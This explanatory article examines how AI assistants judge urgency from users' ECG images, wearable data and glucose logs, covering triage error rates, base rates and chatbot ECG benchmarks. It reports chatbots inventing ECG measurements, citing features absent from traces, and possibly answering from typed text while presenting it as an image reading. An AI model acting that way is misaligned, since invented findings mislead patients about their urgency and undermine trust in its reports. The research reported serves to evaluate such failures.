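# How AI assistants should judge urgency when users share ECGs, glucose logs and wearable data

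## Missed emergencies, false alarms and how urgency is measured

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot can now read a person's own health data, from photographed test results to years of smartwatch measurements. People who share such data often want to know whether they need care, and how soon. Suppose a 45-year-old uploads a screenshot from a watch at eleven at night and asks, "Should I be worried?" The screenshot shows a resting heart rate of 118 beats per minute over the past hour, compared with a usual 64. The cause could be a fever, a few drinks, a panic attack or a loose strap, but it could also be a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can kill within hours. The assistant has to recommend something, even if only to keep an eye on it.

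### Who offers these assistants, and how many people use them

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, at first for a small group from a waitlist. It connects the chatbot to medical records and to apps such as Apple Health and MyFitnessPal. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (Goldman, 2026) reports that some people were already uploading blood tests and scans without it. The general release to US adults began in July, and *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that early testers held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the dedicated health space. ChatGPT can therefore now use connected data in any conversation, with permission, which matters for triage. *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the Android version followed in November.

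Other companies introduced health features in the same months. Anthropic also launched Claude's health connections in January (Fortune, 2026). They are in beta for paying US subscribers, who can link lab results, health records, Apple Health and Android Health Connect. Microsoft launched Copilot Health in March and still describes it as a preview. Google has added an AI coach to its Google Health app. Evans (2026) reviewed the coach in June in *I wanted to hate Google Health's new AI Coach chatbot*. In September, Apple (2026) announced a redesigned Health app, due late in the year, that uses Apple's own AI models to comment on a user's data.

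OpenAI's count of people who ask ChatGPT health questions each week rose from 230 million in January to more than 300 million in July, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Microsoft says it receives well over 50 million health questions a day. Both figures cover all health questions, most of which have nothing to do with an emergency. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), a test of how chatbots handle patients' questions, cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a clinician. The paper also cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Copilot, in which nearly one in five concerned the user's own symptoms or condition. Questions about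 personal symptoms became more common in the evening and at night, when most clinics are closed.

### Two kinds of error

Triage means deciding what level of care a person needs and how soon. The recommended action is called the disposition, such as home care, a routine appointment, same-day care or the emergency department. Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the person needs, such as telling someone with a blood clot to rest at home. Over-triage means recommending more urgent care than necessary, such as sending someone to the emergency department because a loose strap on their wearable caused an abnormal reading.

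Under-triage produces the cases that reach the courts. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026 over advice from an older model, GPT-4o. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026) summarises the complaint, which alleges that ChatGPT dismissed his dizziness and blood pressure swings and told him he would need eight to ten more episodes before they warranted serious concern. The complaint also alleges that he delayed treatment for roughly six weeks and nearly died of a massive pulmonary embolism. Asked about the case, an OpenAI executive told reporters that treating chatbots as the sole explanation for people's medical decisions is an oversimplification.

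Over-triage is harder to trace because it places small burdens on many people, such as a bill, a lost night or a longer queue. Those burdens can add up to real harm. Hua and colleagues cite research linking crowding in emergency departments with delayed care and adverse outcomes, so a needless visit may harm other patients, including people who have never used an assistant.

Researchers measure missed emergencies and false alarms separately. In the simplest version, the assistant either sends a person to the emergency department or does not. Sensitivity is the share of people with a true emergency whom it sends, and specificity is the share of people without one whom it does not send. The under-triage rate for emergencies is therefore one minus sensitivity, and the over-triage rate for everyone else is one minus specificity. For example, an independent test early in 2026 found that ChatGPT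 Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, which is a sensitivity of about 48%.

A user who has just received an alarm needs a third number, the positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are true. It depends on both the system and the base rate, which is how common emergencies are among the people who ask.

### Why most alarms can be false

The base rate of emergencies strongly affects what share of alarms are true. Suppose 50 of 10,000 uploads come from people with a true emergency, and a system has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The system finds 45 of the 50 emergencies and misses 5. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,950 people, or about 498. Of its roughly 543 alarms, 45 are true, a positive predictive value of about 8%. Among the people it reassures, about 1 in 1,900 has an emergency.

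The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The result depends heavily on the base rate and the quality of the system. Some counts are fractions because they are averages per 10,000 uploads.

| Emergencies per 10,000 | Sensitivity / specificity | Found | Missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
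|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% / 95% | 4.5 | 0.5 | 500 | 1% |
| 50 | 90% / 95% | 45 | 5 | 498 | 8% |
| 500 | 90% / 95% | 450 | 50 | 475 | 49% |
| 50 | 99% / 99% | 49.5 | 0.5 | 99.5 | 33% |

The last row uses percentages from OpenAI. Ashley Alexander, the company's vice president of health products, said in July 2026 that its latest GPT-5 models correctly recommended emergency care more than 99% of the time and avoided needless escalation 99% of the time, Fierce Healthcare reported. Those results come from the company's own evaluations. Even if the models did as well on real uploads, two in three alarms would be false at this base rate.

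Overall accuracy is a poor measure when emergencies are rare. In the main example, a system that never raised an alarm would be right 99.5% of the time, while the system that finds 45 emergencies is right only 95% of the time. Test sets also tend to have a much larger share of urgent cases than everyday use does, because researchers need enough of them to count the misses. In CARE-Bench, 197 of the 1,059 points at which an assistant must respond call for urgent care, nearly one in five. Sensitivity and specificity can carry over from a test to real users if the cases are similar, but the positive predictive value can do so only if the base rate is similar too.

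### When the risk is high enough to act

An 8% chance that an alarm is true may sound like a reason to ignore it. That depends on what each mistake costs. Let H be the cost of a needless emergency visit and M the cost of a missed emergency, each measured against what the right decision would have cost. Let p be the probability of an emergency. Sending the person to hospital then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × H, since the visit is needless only when there is no emergency. Keeping the person at home has an expected cost of p × M. Escalating is the better choice when

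p × M > (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to p > H / (H + M).

If a missed emergency is 100 times as bad as a needless visit, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. The illustrative system flags people whose risk is 8%, far above the threshold, and reassures people whose risk is about 0.05%, far below it. Its false alarms do 498H of harm and its misses do 500H, roughly 1,000H in all, compared with 5,000H if nobody were sent to hospital and 9,950H if everybody were. Using the system would do more harm than sending nobody only if a missed emergency were less than about 11 times as bad as a needless visit.

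Real advice has more than two options, and each extra option adds a threshold. Suppose that needless same-day care does a fifth as much harm as a needless emergency visit, and that sending an emergency to same-day care first causes a delay that does 20H of harm. Comparing the options in pairs, as before, gives two cut-offs. Home care is best below a risk of about 0.25%, the emergency department is best above just under 4%, and "be seen today" is best in between. These cut-offs replace the single threshold of 1%, and many ambiguous readings will fall between them.

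Some intermediate actions gather information instead of providing care. Repeating a measurement takes minutes and is worth doing when the wait is safe and the new reading could move the risk across a threshold. Someone with crushing chest pain should not stop to retake a pulse. The same test applies to asking a question, which Hua and colleagues score as a separate action alongside self-care, non-urgent care and urgent care. An assistant can also give conditional escalation advice, telling the user to stay at home but go to the emergency department if a stated sign or measurement appears. The time of day limits the options. At eleven at night, a same-day appointment may be unavailable, and the person with a heart rate of 118 may have to choose between going to the emergency department and waiting until morning.

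People disagree about where to set the thresholds because they disagree about H and M. A needless visit is a small burden for a well-insured person who lives near a hospital but a heavy one for someone without insurance, transport or childcare. Staff in a crowded department also consider burdens that the visitor doesn't see. A company may worry more about one missed clot than a thousand needless visits, because the missed clot is what brings a lawsuit. M also varies with the condition, because it measures the harm that delay adds. An hour's delay matters much more for a large pulmonary embolism than for most cases of atrial fibrillation (AF), an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke but is often not an emergency.

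Triage test scores also depend on judgements about how bad a missed emergency is compared with a needless visit. Most tests compare an assistant's answer with a reference label, the urgency level that experts assigned to the case. If the only options are "emergency" and "home care", a doctor who labels a case with a 2% risk "emergency" has in effect decided that a missed emergency is at least 49 times as bad as a needless visit. A colleague who agrees completely about the medicine may still choose "home care" because they put that ratio lower.

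### Alarm fatigue

The threshold formula treats each alarm as a separate event, but one false alarm can change how a person responds to the next. Alarm fatigue is the tendency to ignore warnings after many false ones. Hospitals saw it with bedside monitors and prescribing software long before it arose with chatbots. Hua and colleagues cite clinical alarm research by Woo and Bacon (2020), which identifies alarm fatigue as a safety concern, and Poly and colleagues (2020), who report high override rates for medication warnings.

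How far this carries over to people at home is uncertain. A nurse may hear dozens of alarms in a shift, while a user may get a handful in a year, but a user, unlike a nurse, can uninstall the system. If users do react in a similar way, a more sensitive system can end up helping fewer people, so sensitivity alone is a poor target. In an invented example, 90% of users act on the alarms of the illustrative system, so about 40 of the 45 emergencies it detects reach hospital. If its makers tune it to catch 48 emergencies, with about 2,000 false alarms, and the share of users who act drops to 80%, about 38 reach hospital.

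### Two senses of calibration

Writers on medical AI use "calibration" in two ways. In forecasting, a system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match outcomes, so about 10% of the cases it gives a 10% risk turn out to be emergencies. This property is useful but weak, because a system that gave every one of the 10,000 uploads a risk of 0.5% would be perfectly calibrated but would not identify any emergencies.

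Urgency calibration, the kind of calibration that matters most for a worried user, is how well the urgency of the advice matches the risk. An assistant can estimate risk accurately and still give advice with the wrong urgency. For example, it might correctly estimate a 5% risk of a clot and then suggest a good night's sleep, which is bad advice if M is 100 times H. An assistant might also send the right people to hospital without ever mentioning a probability. Measuring urgency calibration requires separate counts of under-triage and over-triage, because the two can cancel out in an average. An assistant that sent half of its emergencies home and half of its minor cases to hospital might recommend about the right amount of care overall.

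### What raw data add to described symptoms

Someone who types "my chest hurts" has already noticed a problem and judged it worth mentioning, whereas a sensor records everything, including its own faults. Where dangerous values are rare, the faults can outnumber them. Suppose that 1 reading in 1,000 is truly dangerous and that poor skin contact makes another 1 in 100 look dangerous. Only about one alarming reading in eleven is then real. If a second reading also looks dangerous, and faults in the two readings are independent, the chance that the danger is real rises to about ten in eleven. This is why it makes sense to repeat a measurement before acting on it, provided that the person feels well. Repeating it doesn't help if the cause of the fault persists, as with a loose strap, so the user should tighten the strap first or count the pulse by hand.

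Context is often missing as well. The screenshot of the heart rate doesn't show whether the person is short of breath, has a swollen calf or came home from surgery last week, and any of those would change the advice more than another hour of watch data. Connected records can supply some of this context, but OpenAI warns its users that they may be incomplete or out of date, and gives the example of a medication that stays on the list after the person has stopped taking it. A pulse of 118 has a different meaning in a person who takes a drug to slow the heart than in one who stopped taking it a week ago. The company adds that the available data vary by app and that some proprietary scores may not transfer, so an assistant may find no warning sign in the record because the measurement that would have shown it is missing.

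Long records nearly always contain an abnormal value. Many normal ranges cover the middle 95% of healthy results, so a healthy person with 20 independent measurements has a 64% chance of at least one result outside its range. A year of nightly readings judged against a person's own 95% range will contain about 18 nights outside it. Newer devices add more readings, and Apple's latest watches measure heart rate variability, the variation in time between beats, more often than before. An assistant that looks for abnormal values in such a record will find them, and one chatbot graded a user's watch data F. A change that persists or appears in several measures at once is better evidence of a problem than the worst value in a long file.

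Finally, the assistant may misread the data. It can take a wrong digit from a screenshot, confuse two units, or treat last year's result as today's. Advice that fits the misread data can then overstate or understate the real urgency. Summaries carry risks too. A study in *Nature* found that Google's health agent beat the company's general model, Gemini, on personal health tasks but left safety gaps in 17% of its summaries, according to Diaz (2026), in *Google’s health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps*. The assistant can partly guard against misreadings by repeating the value, unit and time of the reading before it gives advice, since the user has the original and can spot a 118 that has become 178.

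## ECG images shown to chatbots

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and it is one of the few test results a person can photograph that may show an emergency in progress. Users mainly share two kinds with chatbots, the 12-lead ECG from a clinic or hospital and the single-lead strip from a smartwatch. In most tests from 2025 and 2026, general chatbots read 12-lead images poorly but wrote fluent reports, so a user has little chance of spotting the errors.

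### What a 12-lead ECG measures

For a 12-lead ECG, a nurse or technician attaches ten electrodes to the limbs and chest. The machine combines their signals into twelve traces, or leads, that show the heart's electrical activity from different angles. Clinicians read the leads in groups because each group faces a different wall of the heart, as Ahammad, Abbott and Dorraki (2026) explain in *Physiology-Aware CNN and Zero-Shot Multimodal LLMs for ECG Image Classification*. For example, leads II, III and aVF face the lower wall, and V3 and V4 face the front.

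A normal heartbeat leaves three marks on the trace. The small P wave appears as the upper chambers activate, the tall, narrow QRS complex as the lower chambers activate, and the T wave as the lower chambers recover. Each 1 mm square on ECG paper normally represents 0.1 millivolts vertically and, at the usual speed of 25 mm per second, 40 milliseconds horizontally. Heart rate in beats per minute is 60 divided by the number of seconds between beats. Some hospitals print at 50 mm per second, and a reader who overlooks this will double every interval and halve the heart rate, so a normal 70 beats per minute becomes an alarming 35.

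Soubh, Rasenack and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots in *Performance of Vision-Enabled Large Language Models in Image-Based Electrocardiogram Interpretation*. The table gives the cut-offs they used for the other main measurements.

| Measurement | What it covers | Cut-off for an abnormal result |
|---|---|---|
| PR interval | Start of the P wave to start of the QRS complex | Over 200 ms (5 small squares at 25 mm per second) |
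| QRS duration | Width of the QRS complex | Over 120 ms (3 small squares) |
| QTc interval | Start of the QRS complex to end of the T wave, corrected for heart rate | Over 450 ms |
| ST segment | Height of the line between the QRS complex and the T wave | Raised by at least 1 mm (2 mm in leads V2 and V3) or lowered by at least 2 mm, in neighbouring leads |

The QT interval needs a correction because it shortens as the heart speeds up. Bazett's formula divides it by the square root of the time between beats in seconds. A QT of 400 ms gives a corrected value (QTc) of 400 ms at 60 beats per minute, but about 516 ms at 100, which is well into the abnormal range. A chatbot that misjudges the heart rate will therefore get the QTc wrong.

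### Which findings need an ambulance

In someone with chest pain or breathlessness, ST elevation in neighbouring leads suggests that a clot has blocked a heart artery. Ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the lower chambers, can turn into cardiac arrest. In complete heart block, no signals pass from the upper chambers to the lower ones, and the pulse can drop so far that the person faints. All three call for an ambulance. Atrial fibrillation (AF) does too if it comes with chest pain, fainting, severe breathlessness or signs of a stroke, but many people with AF can safely see a doctor without calling an ambulance. A slightly long PR interval, an occasional early beat or the scar of an old heart attack rarely needs emergency care.

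An ECG can reveal a heart attack, but a normal ECG does not rule one out. Some heart attacks cause no ST elevation, and the first recording may look normal. Doctors therefore repeat the ECG and test the blood for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. A person with crushing chest pain needs an ambulance whatever the image shows.

A watch ECG measures the voltage between one wrist and a finger of the other hand, which gives roughly lead I, a view of the heart from the left side. Doctors look for ST elevation in neighbouring leads that face the same wall of the heart, but the watch records only one lead. A heart attack in the lower wall may leave little sign in lead I. A "sinus rhythm" label means that the heart's natural pacemaker is setting the beat, which is often still true during a heart attack.

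A single lead is much better for judging rhythm than the shape of the waves. *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer from hospital to point-of-care devices* (2026) reports results for eight dedicated ECG models given only lead I. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random abnormal trace above a random normal one, so guessing scores 50%. The best model scored 95.5% on a Brazilian dataset with six labels for rhythm and conduction, and 75.1% on a German set of labels for wave shape. The datasets differ in other ways, so the missing leads may explain only part of that gap.

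### Seventy traces from a heart ward

Soubh and colleagues tested chatbots on 70 twelve-lead ECG images from consecutive patients admitted to a heart rhythm ward in Göttingen, Germany, in June 2025. They first deleted the personal details and the machine's printed measurements. Two physicians read every trace by hand, agreed on 97.3% of the answers, and settled the rest by discussion.

In July and August 2025 the team uploaded each image to the public versions of six models: OpenAI's ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini 2.5. In the prompt, the team gave the paper speed, told the model to work through the leads one at a time, and then asked nine questions. The questions covered the rhythm, first-degree atrioventricular (AV) block (a long PR interval), conduction block in the lower chambers and its type, a long QTc,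 early beats from the upper and the lower chambers, ST changes that suggest poor blood supply, and the heart's electrical axis.

ChatGPT-5 did best, with 493 of 630 answers correct (78.3%). Based on the number of patients with each finding, a reader who never looked at the images and always gave the most common answer, such as "sinus rhythm" or "no", would have had 497 correct (79%), four more than ChatGPT-5.

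Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging sensitivity and specificity, so always answering "no" to a yes-or-no question scores 50%. The six models scored between 50.1% (Claude Opus 4.1) and 61.8% (ChatGPT-5).

| Finding | Traces with it (of 70) | Found by ChatGPT-5 | Most found by any of the six | Accuracy of always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AF | 9 | 0 | 1 | 81% |
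| First-degree AV block | 9 | 0 | 2 | 87% |
| Conduction block in the lower chambers | 25 | 15 | 21 | 64% |
| Long QTc | 22 | 5 | 10 | 69% |
| Early beats, upper chambers | 3 | 0 | 0 | 96% |
| Early beats, lower chambers | 10 | 1 | 1 | 86% |
| ST changes | 14 | 2 | 3 | 80% |
| Abnormal axis | 12 | 8 | 8 | 83% |

ChatGPT-5 found 31 of the 104 abnormalities in the table, about 30%. Its 78% accuracy came mostly from the many normal answers. Copilot and Claude Sonnet 4 answered "no" to the ST question for every patient, so they were 80% accurate but missed all 14 patients with ST changes. Models that found more abnormalities often raised many false alarms. ChatGPT-4 caught 21 of 25 conduction blocks but also reported a block in 41 of the 45 patients without one. Gemini 2.5 found three ST changes, the most of any model, but also reported 13 false ones.

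When asked whether ECGs showed ST changes, ChatGPT-5 answered "no" for 67 traces, but 12 of those (18%) did have them. The rate among all 70 patients was 20%, so a "no" barely lowered the odds of ST changes and gives a user little reason for reassurance.

The study included only nine cases of AF, so a model that found none of them could still have a true sensitivity of up to 30%. A rhythm ward also sees more abnormal traces than most places do, and none of the 70 showed ventricular tachycardia or advanced heart block, so the study doesn't cover some of the worst emergencies. A different prompt might have improved the results. Soubh and colleagues suggest that the models shrink each image before processing it, which would blur the millimetre differences used to judge whether a PR or QT interval is too long.

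A smaller comparison had more favourable results. *How well do large language models interpret ECGs?* (Kamalanathan, Downes and Sahai, 2026) tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 70 ECGs from a series of teaching books. The models averaged between 5.4 and 6.1 on a 7-point scale. However, teaching cases tend to be clean examples, and the published cases and their answers may have been in the models' training data. The unpublished ward ECGs are a better guide to what a user would upload.

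### A small model that learned from measurements

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing as Cardiologists Do*, tested later models and compared them with their own, LuminaECG. Their paper of August 2026 argues that general models fail because nobody has taught them to connect a diagnosis with something measurable on the trace. The team built its training material from 719,828 hospital recordings in four steps:

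1. Software locates the P, QRS and T waves in each lead and calculates 303 values, including intervals, ST levels and heart rate.
2. A program draws the ECG on a standard grid and colours the P waves green, the QRS complexes red and the T waves blue.
3. GPT-4o receives the values and the hospital machine's diagnostic statements, but not the image, and writes an eight-part report. It may not add a diagnosis that the machine didn't make, and it must link each conclusion to evidence, such as first-degree AV block to a PR interval above 200 ms.
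4. A small general model with two billion parameters learns to write that report from the coloured image. Training adjusts only a small set of added weights.

The main safety test used 4,396 German recordings that were not in the training data. They contained 2,569 instances of eleven findings that the team classed as critical. LuminaECG reported 50.8% of them, Claude Opus 4.7 reported 9.6%, GPT-5.4 7.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 5.1%. For AF, LuminaECG reached 92% and no leading general model exceeded 16%. The general models' low AF scores match those from Göttingen, although the team, images and models were different.

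Among the general models, the Claude, GPT and Qwen models wrote reports in which between 63% and 72% of the claims were false. Gemini mainly failed by omission, leaving out 64% of the findings. LuminaECG's false-claim and omission rates were both 21%. These percentages must count something broader than the eleven critical findings, since LuminaECG missed 49% of those. Invented abnormalities lead to over-triage, and omitted findings lead to under-triage because the report reads like a normal result.

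Two examples in the paper show how an invented reading can look like a measurement. The first patient had atrial fibrillation, in which the P waves disappear, so there is no PR interval to measure. Qwen3-VL-235B, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all reported sinus rhythm with a PR interval of about 160 ms. The second patient had a PR interval of about 204 ms, and all four models again wrote 160. Qwen gave the same heart rate and the same four intervals for both patients. Across 79,981 recordings, six of the seven large general models, and the small model before its training, had average PR errors between 24 and 26 ms. Such similar errors would be expected if the models were mostly writing down a typical value. Heart rate readings were more accurate, with an average error of 6.5 beats per minute for GPT-5.4 and 0.4 for LuminaECG.

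The claim that LuminaECG closes the safety gap needs qualification. Its list of critical findings includes old heart attacks and left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle. Both matter for long-term care, but neither needs an ambulance by itself, and the two bundle branch blocks on the list often don't either. Gao and colleagues give separate recall figures for AF, left ventricular hypertrophy and left bundle branch block, but not for ventricular tachycardia, complete heart block or ST elevation. The 50.8% recall therefore doesn't measure how many true emergencies the model caught, and it means about half of the listed findings went unreported.

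The team was also scoring its own model, LuminaECG, which was the only one trained on the report format. Gemini's reports shared almost no wording with the reference reports, so some of its omissions may reflect a failure to follow the format. In both the training and test images, software had coloured the waves in the same way using the digital signal, which is not available from a user's photograph of a printout.

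On 827 Brazilian ECGs with six possible diagnoses, LuminaECG scored 0.840 on F1, a measure that combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. Medical students scored 0.817, emergency residents 0.829, and two cardiologists 0.902 and 0.935. A dedicated network from 2020 that reads the signal directly scored 0.925. The paper describes the six diagnoses as red flags, but they include first-degree AV block and a slow or fast sinus rhythm, which often need no urgent care.

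### Right answers with the wrong evidence

A user or doctor could try to check a chatbot's ECG reading by comparing its explanation with the trace. Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues (2026) tested how far such explanations can be trusted in *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?* They separated perception (whether the described features appear in the signal) from deduction (whether those features support the diagnosis). In "The beats are irregular, so this is AF", identifying the irregular beats is perception, and concluding that they indicate atrial fibrillation (AF) is deduction.

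To check perception, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write code that measured the raw signal and tested every feature an explanation mentioned. In a trial on cardiologists' notes, the checker confirmed 83% of the individual findings and every finding in 67% of the notes. When the team reversed key terms, such as by changing "elevation" to "depression", only 12% of the notes passed. To check deduction, they removed the diagnosis from each explanation and tested whether the remaining text matched published criteria for the correct condition.

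In these tests, published in March 2026, the ECG signal fully supported only 15% to 16% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's explanations. Most other models scored below 10%, though two models trained on ECG signals reached 25% to 30% on some tasks. The standard is strict, since a single false feature fails an explanation, but the cardiologists scored 67% under the same standard.

Across models and tasks, the accuracy of the final diagnosis correlated strongly with deduction (0.70) and only weakly with perception (0.18). In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly diagnosed a heart attack but cited deep Q waves that the trace didn't contain. Xu and colleagues infer that the model picked the diagnosis first, then supplied the textbook evidence for it. A user who checks that explanation against a cardiology website will find that it fits, because the error is in the description of the trace.

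In *ECG Mirage*, Liang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tested more directly whether the image matters. They gave models an emergency patient's notes with the patient's own ECG, another patient's ECG or no ECG, and asked them to predict an outcome. If a model uses the trace, the wrong one should make it less accurate. For admission to intensive care, Qwen3.5-4B had a balanced accuracy of 52.3% with the right ECG, 52.5% with the wrong one and 53.4% with none. Across four models and two tasks, the right ECG gave no consistent advantage. These were small open models, and they were predicting outcomes instead of reading traces, so the result may not hold for the largest chatbots. Still, it raises the concern that when a user uploads an ECG with a typed description, an assistant could base its whole answer on the text and present it as a reading of the image.

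### The waveform or the printed text

Many ECG machines print their own measurements and a provisional diagnosis at the top of the page. A chatbot could copy that text and appear to have read the waves. In September 2025, Lee, Yoo and colleagues raised this possibility in *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, which compared two general models with ECG Buddy, a dedicated program approved by South Korea's regulator. They used 928 images from a hospital in Pakistan, 239 of them from patients having a heart attack, and cropped out the surrounding text.

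| Model | Heart attacks found (of 239) | False alarms (of 689) | Sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 87 | 164 | 36% / 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (May 2025 release) | 232 | 646 | 97% / 6% |
| ECG Buddy | 231 | 20 | 97% / 97% |

The two general models received the same prompt and erred in opposite directions. GPT-4o missed nearly two-thirds of the heart attacks, while Gemini reported a heart attack in almost everybody. Two clinicians reviewed a sample of the explanations and judged 2 of GPT-4o's 40 and 12 of Gemini's 37 to be fully correct.

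Lee and colleagues suggest that general models may depend mainly on text. The models did badly without it, but the team never tested the same images with the text left in, so the study didn't measure how much the text would have helped. Four of the six authors work for the company that makes ECG Buddy, including its founder, so an independent repeat would make the program's figures more convincing. The images did, however, contain information that software could find. Ahammad and colleagues found the same with small networks they trained themselves.

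Copying the printed line would be useful if the assistant said it was doing so. According to *ECG-R1* (2026), software normally measures the trace and proposes a diagnosis, which a clinician then checks. Chatbots are also much better with written results than with ECG images. *CardioBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, July 2026) tested seven general models on 13 cardiology tasks. The models did best at organising written test reports, with an average score of 86 out of 100, and worst at reading ECG images, with an average of 17 and a best score of 20. The scores combine the share of required points with an overall quality rating, so 17 doesn't mean that 17% of the diagnoses were right.

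### Scores for newer models

Newer models haven't clearly solved the problem. In June 2026, Ahammad and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only whether an ECG was normal. On 1,488 images, the models ranked an abnormal trace above a normal one 51% to 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The team's trained networks did so 92% to 94% of the time. With the grid visible, GPT-5.2 labelled 83% of the abnormal traces as abnormal, but judging by its precision, it also labelled about 83% of the normal ones as abnormal.

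This is the opposite of what happened in Göttingen, where most models tended to answer "no". The wording of the question may partly explain the difference. Models may favour "abnormal" when they must choose between "normal" and "abnormal", but deny most faults when given a list of specific ones. If so, asking "Is anything wrong?" and asking "Do I have ST elevation?" could lead to conflicting advice about the same image.

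Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the most recent general models in these comparisons, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.8-Flash, for *ECG-RSI* in October. The two models answered between 56% and 60% of the questions correctly on three multiple-choice sets. On a fourth set, which requires the complete list of correct answers, they scored 32% and 33%. On three further sets, their F1 scores for naming every diagnosis on a trace ranged from 24 to 43 out of 100. The team's own model, which was trained on ECGs altered to target its earlier mistakes, averaged 46.6 over all seven sets, compared with 44.5 for each general model. None of these scores is high enough to justify sending someone home based on a model's reading of their ECG.

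The benchmarks use different questions and scales, so their scores can't be combined to show a trend. None of these studies tested the GPT-6 series, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, which may read ECGs better. A test on unpublished hospital traces, with missed and invented findings counted separately, would show whether they do.

### What an assistant can say about a trace

An image reading should affect the advice only if it changes the risk. Suppose a person has a 2% chance of a heart attack before the ECG is read. With ChatGPT-5's error rates for ST changes, a negative reading would lower the risk to about 1.75%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rates for heart attacks, a positive reading would raise it to about 2.1%. Either way, the risk stays above 1%, the threshold for recommending a visit if a missed emergency is 100 times as bad as a needless visit. A negative result from ECG Buddy would lower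 the risk to about 0.07% if its published accuracy held for that person. These figures are rough and come from small or specialised samples, but on these figures a general model's reading shouldn't reassure anyone, and its alarms are weak evidence too.

The assistant should ask about symptoms before it discusses the image. Chest pressure, pain that spreads to the arm or jaw, fainting, severe breathlessness and a cold sweat matter more than anything a chatbot can extract from the picture. If the person has chest pressure now, the assistant should tell them to call an ambulance and leave the ECG for the crew to read. Chatbots can also be too slow for an emergency. In the Göttingen test, ChatGPT-5 took a median of 4.6 minutes to begin its answer, and once took 14. Chatbots handle written emergencies better than images, but they still make mistakes. In *CardioBench*, the models averaged 64 out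 of 100 for recognising a developing emergency from a written case. Their emergency treatment plans scored 87 for overall quality but covered only 35% of the required points, so even a plan that looks sound can lack an essential step.

A person without symptoms still needs a clinician to read the trace. The assistant can quote the machine's printed interpretation, attribute it to the machine, explain the terms and ask whether a clinician has reviewed it. If the interpretation mentions an acute heart attack, ventricular tachycardia or complete heart block and nobody has reviewed it, the person needs emergency care even if they feel well. The clinic that made the recording can usually confirm less serious findings. For a watch ECG, the assistant can repeat the watch's rhythm label but should add that a single-lead recording can't rule out a heart attack.

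Software can also read the ECG if its makers have tested it on the same kind of recording. A program validated on 12-lead printouts may fail on a watch strip, and one that detects AF may not look for heart attacks. A language model could pass the recording to such a program and explain the result. The checker that Xu and colleagues built gives some support for this arrangement. Claude Opus 4.5 confirmed 83% of cardiologists' findings when it had the digital signal and a dedicated tool for locating the waves, and 69% without its tools. A phone photograph doesn't contain the digital signal, so an assistant that receives one should ask whether the user can export the original recording.

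## Glucose logs and continuous glucose monitors

Glucose data usually reach an assistant as numbers, which are harder to misread than a photographed ECG. The harder task is judging whether a reading is accurate and how dangerous it is for this person. A reading of 50 mg/dL may mean that someone is close to a seizure, or it may be falsely low because they are sleeping on their sensor.

### How a sensor estimates glucose

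A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) is a small patch with a thin wire that sits under the skin. It measures glucose in interstitial fluid, the fluid between the cells, according to the G7 sensor guide from Dexcom, a large manufacturer. Glucose takes time to pass from the blood into this fluid, so the sensor's readings run several minutes behind blood glucose. The G7 gives a reading every five minutes.

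The delay matters most when glucose is changing fast. If the sensor is ten minutes behind and blood glucose is falling by 3 mg/dL a minute, a reading of 80 means blood glucose is already about 50. After the person eats sugar, the sensor may keep showing a low value while blood glucose recovers, which tempts people to eat more than they need.

Lying on a sensor can make it read falsely low, probably because the squeezed tissue gets less blood, according to *Continuous glucose monitoring in para cyclists*. Dexcom tells users not to put the sensor on a part of the body they lie on while sleeping. *Real-life data of hypoglycemic events in children and adolescents* says these "compression lows" may have inflated its count of night-time lows.

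The user guide for Dexcom's newer G7 15 Day sensor (2025) includes a test on 130 adults with diabetes. A laboratory analyser measured their blood glucose every 10 to 15 minutes during clinic sessions. 94% of sensor readings were close to the blood value, meaning within 20 mg/dL when the blood value was below 70 mg/dL and within 20% otherwise. Low readings were harder to interpret. When the sensor showed 40 to 60 mg/dL, the blood value was in that range 54% of the time, between 61 and 80 mg/dL 42% of the time, and between 81 and 120 mg/dL 4% of the time.

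### Low, very low and urgent low

Researchers and clinicians use glucose ranges from an international consensus. Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) list these ranges in both common units in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes*. *Prevalence of nocturnal hypoglycemia in free-living conditions in adults* names the two levels of low glucose, or hypoglycaemia.

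| Range | mg/dL | mmol/L |
|---|---|---|
| Very low (level 2) | Below 54 | Below 3.0 |
| Low (level 1) | 54 to 69 | 3.0 to 3.9 |
| Target | 70 to 180 | 3.9 to 10.0 |
| High | Above 180 | Above 10.0 |
| Very high | Above 250 | Above 13.9 |

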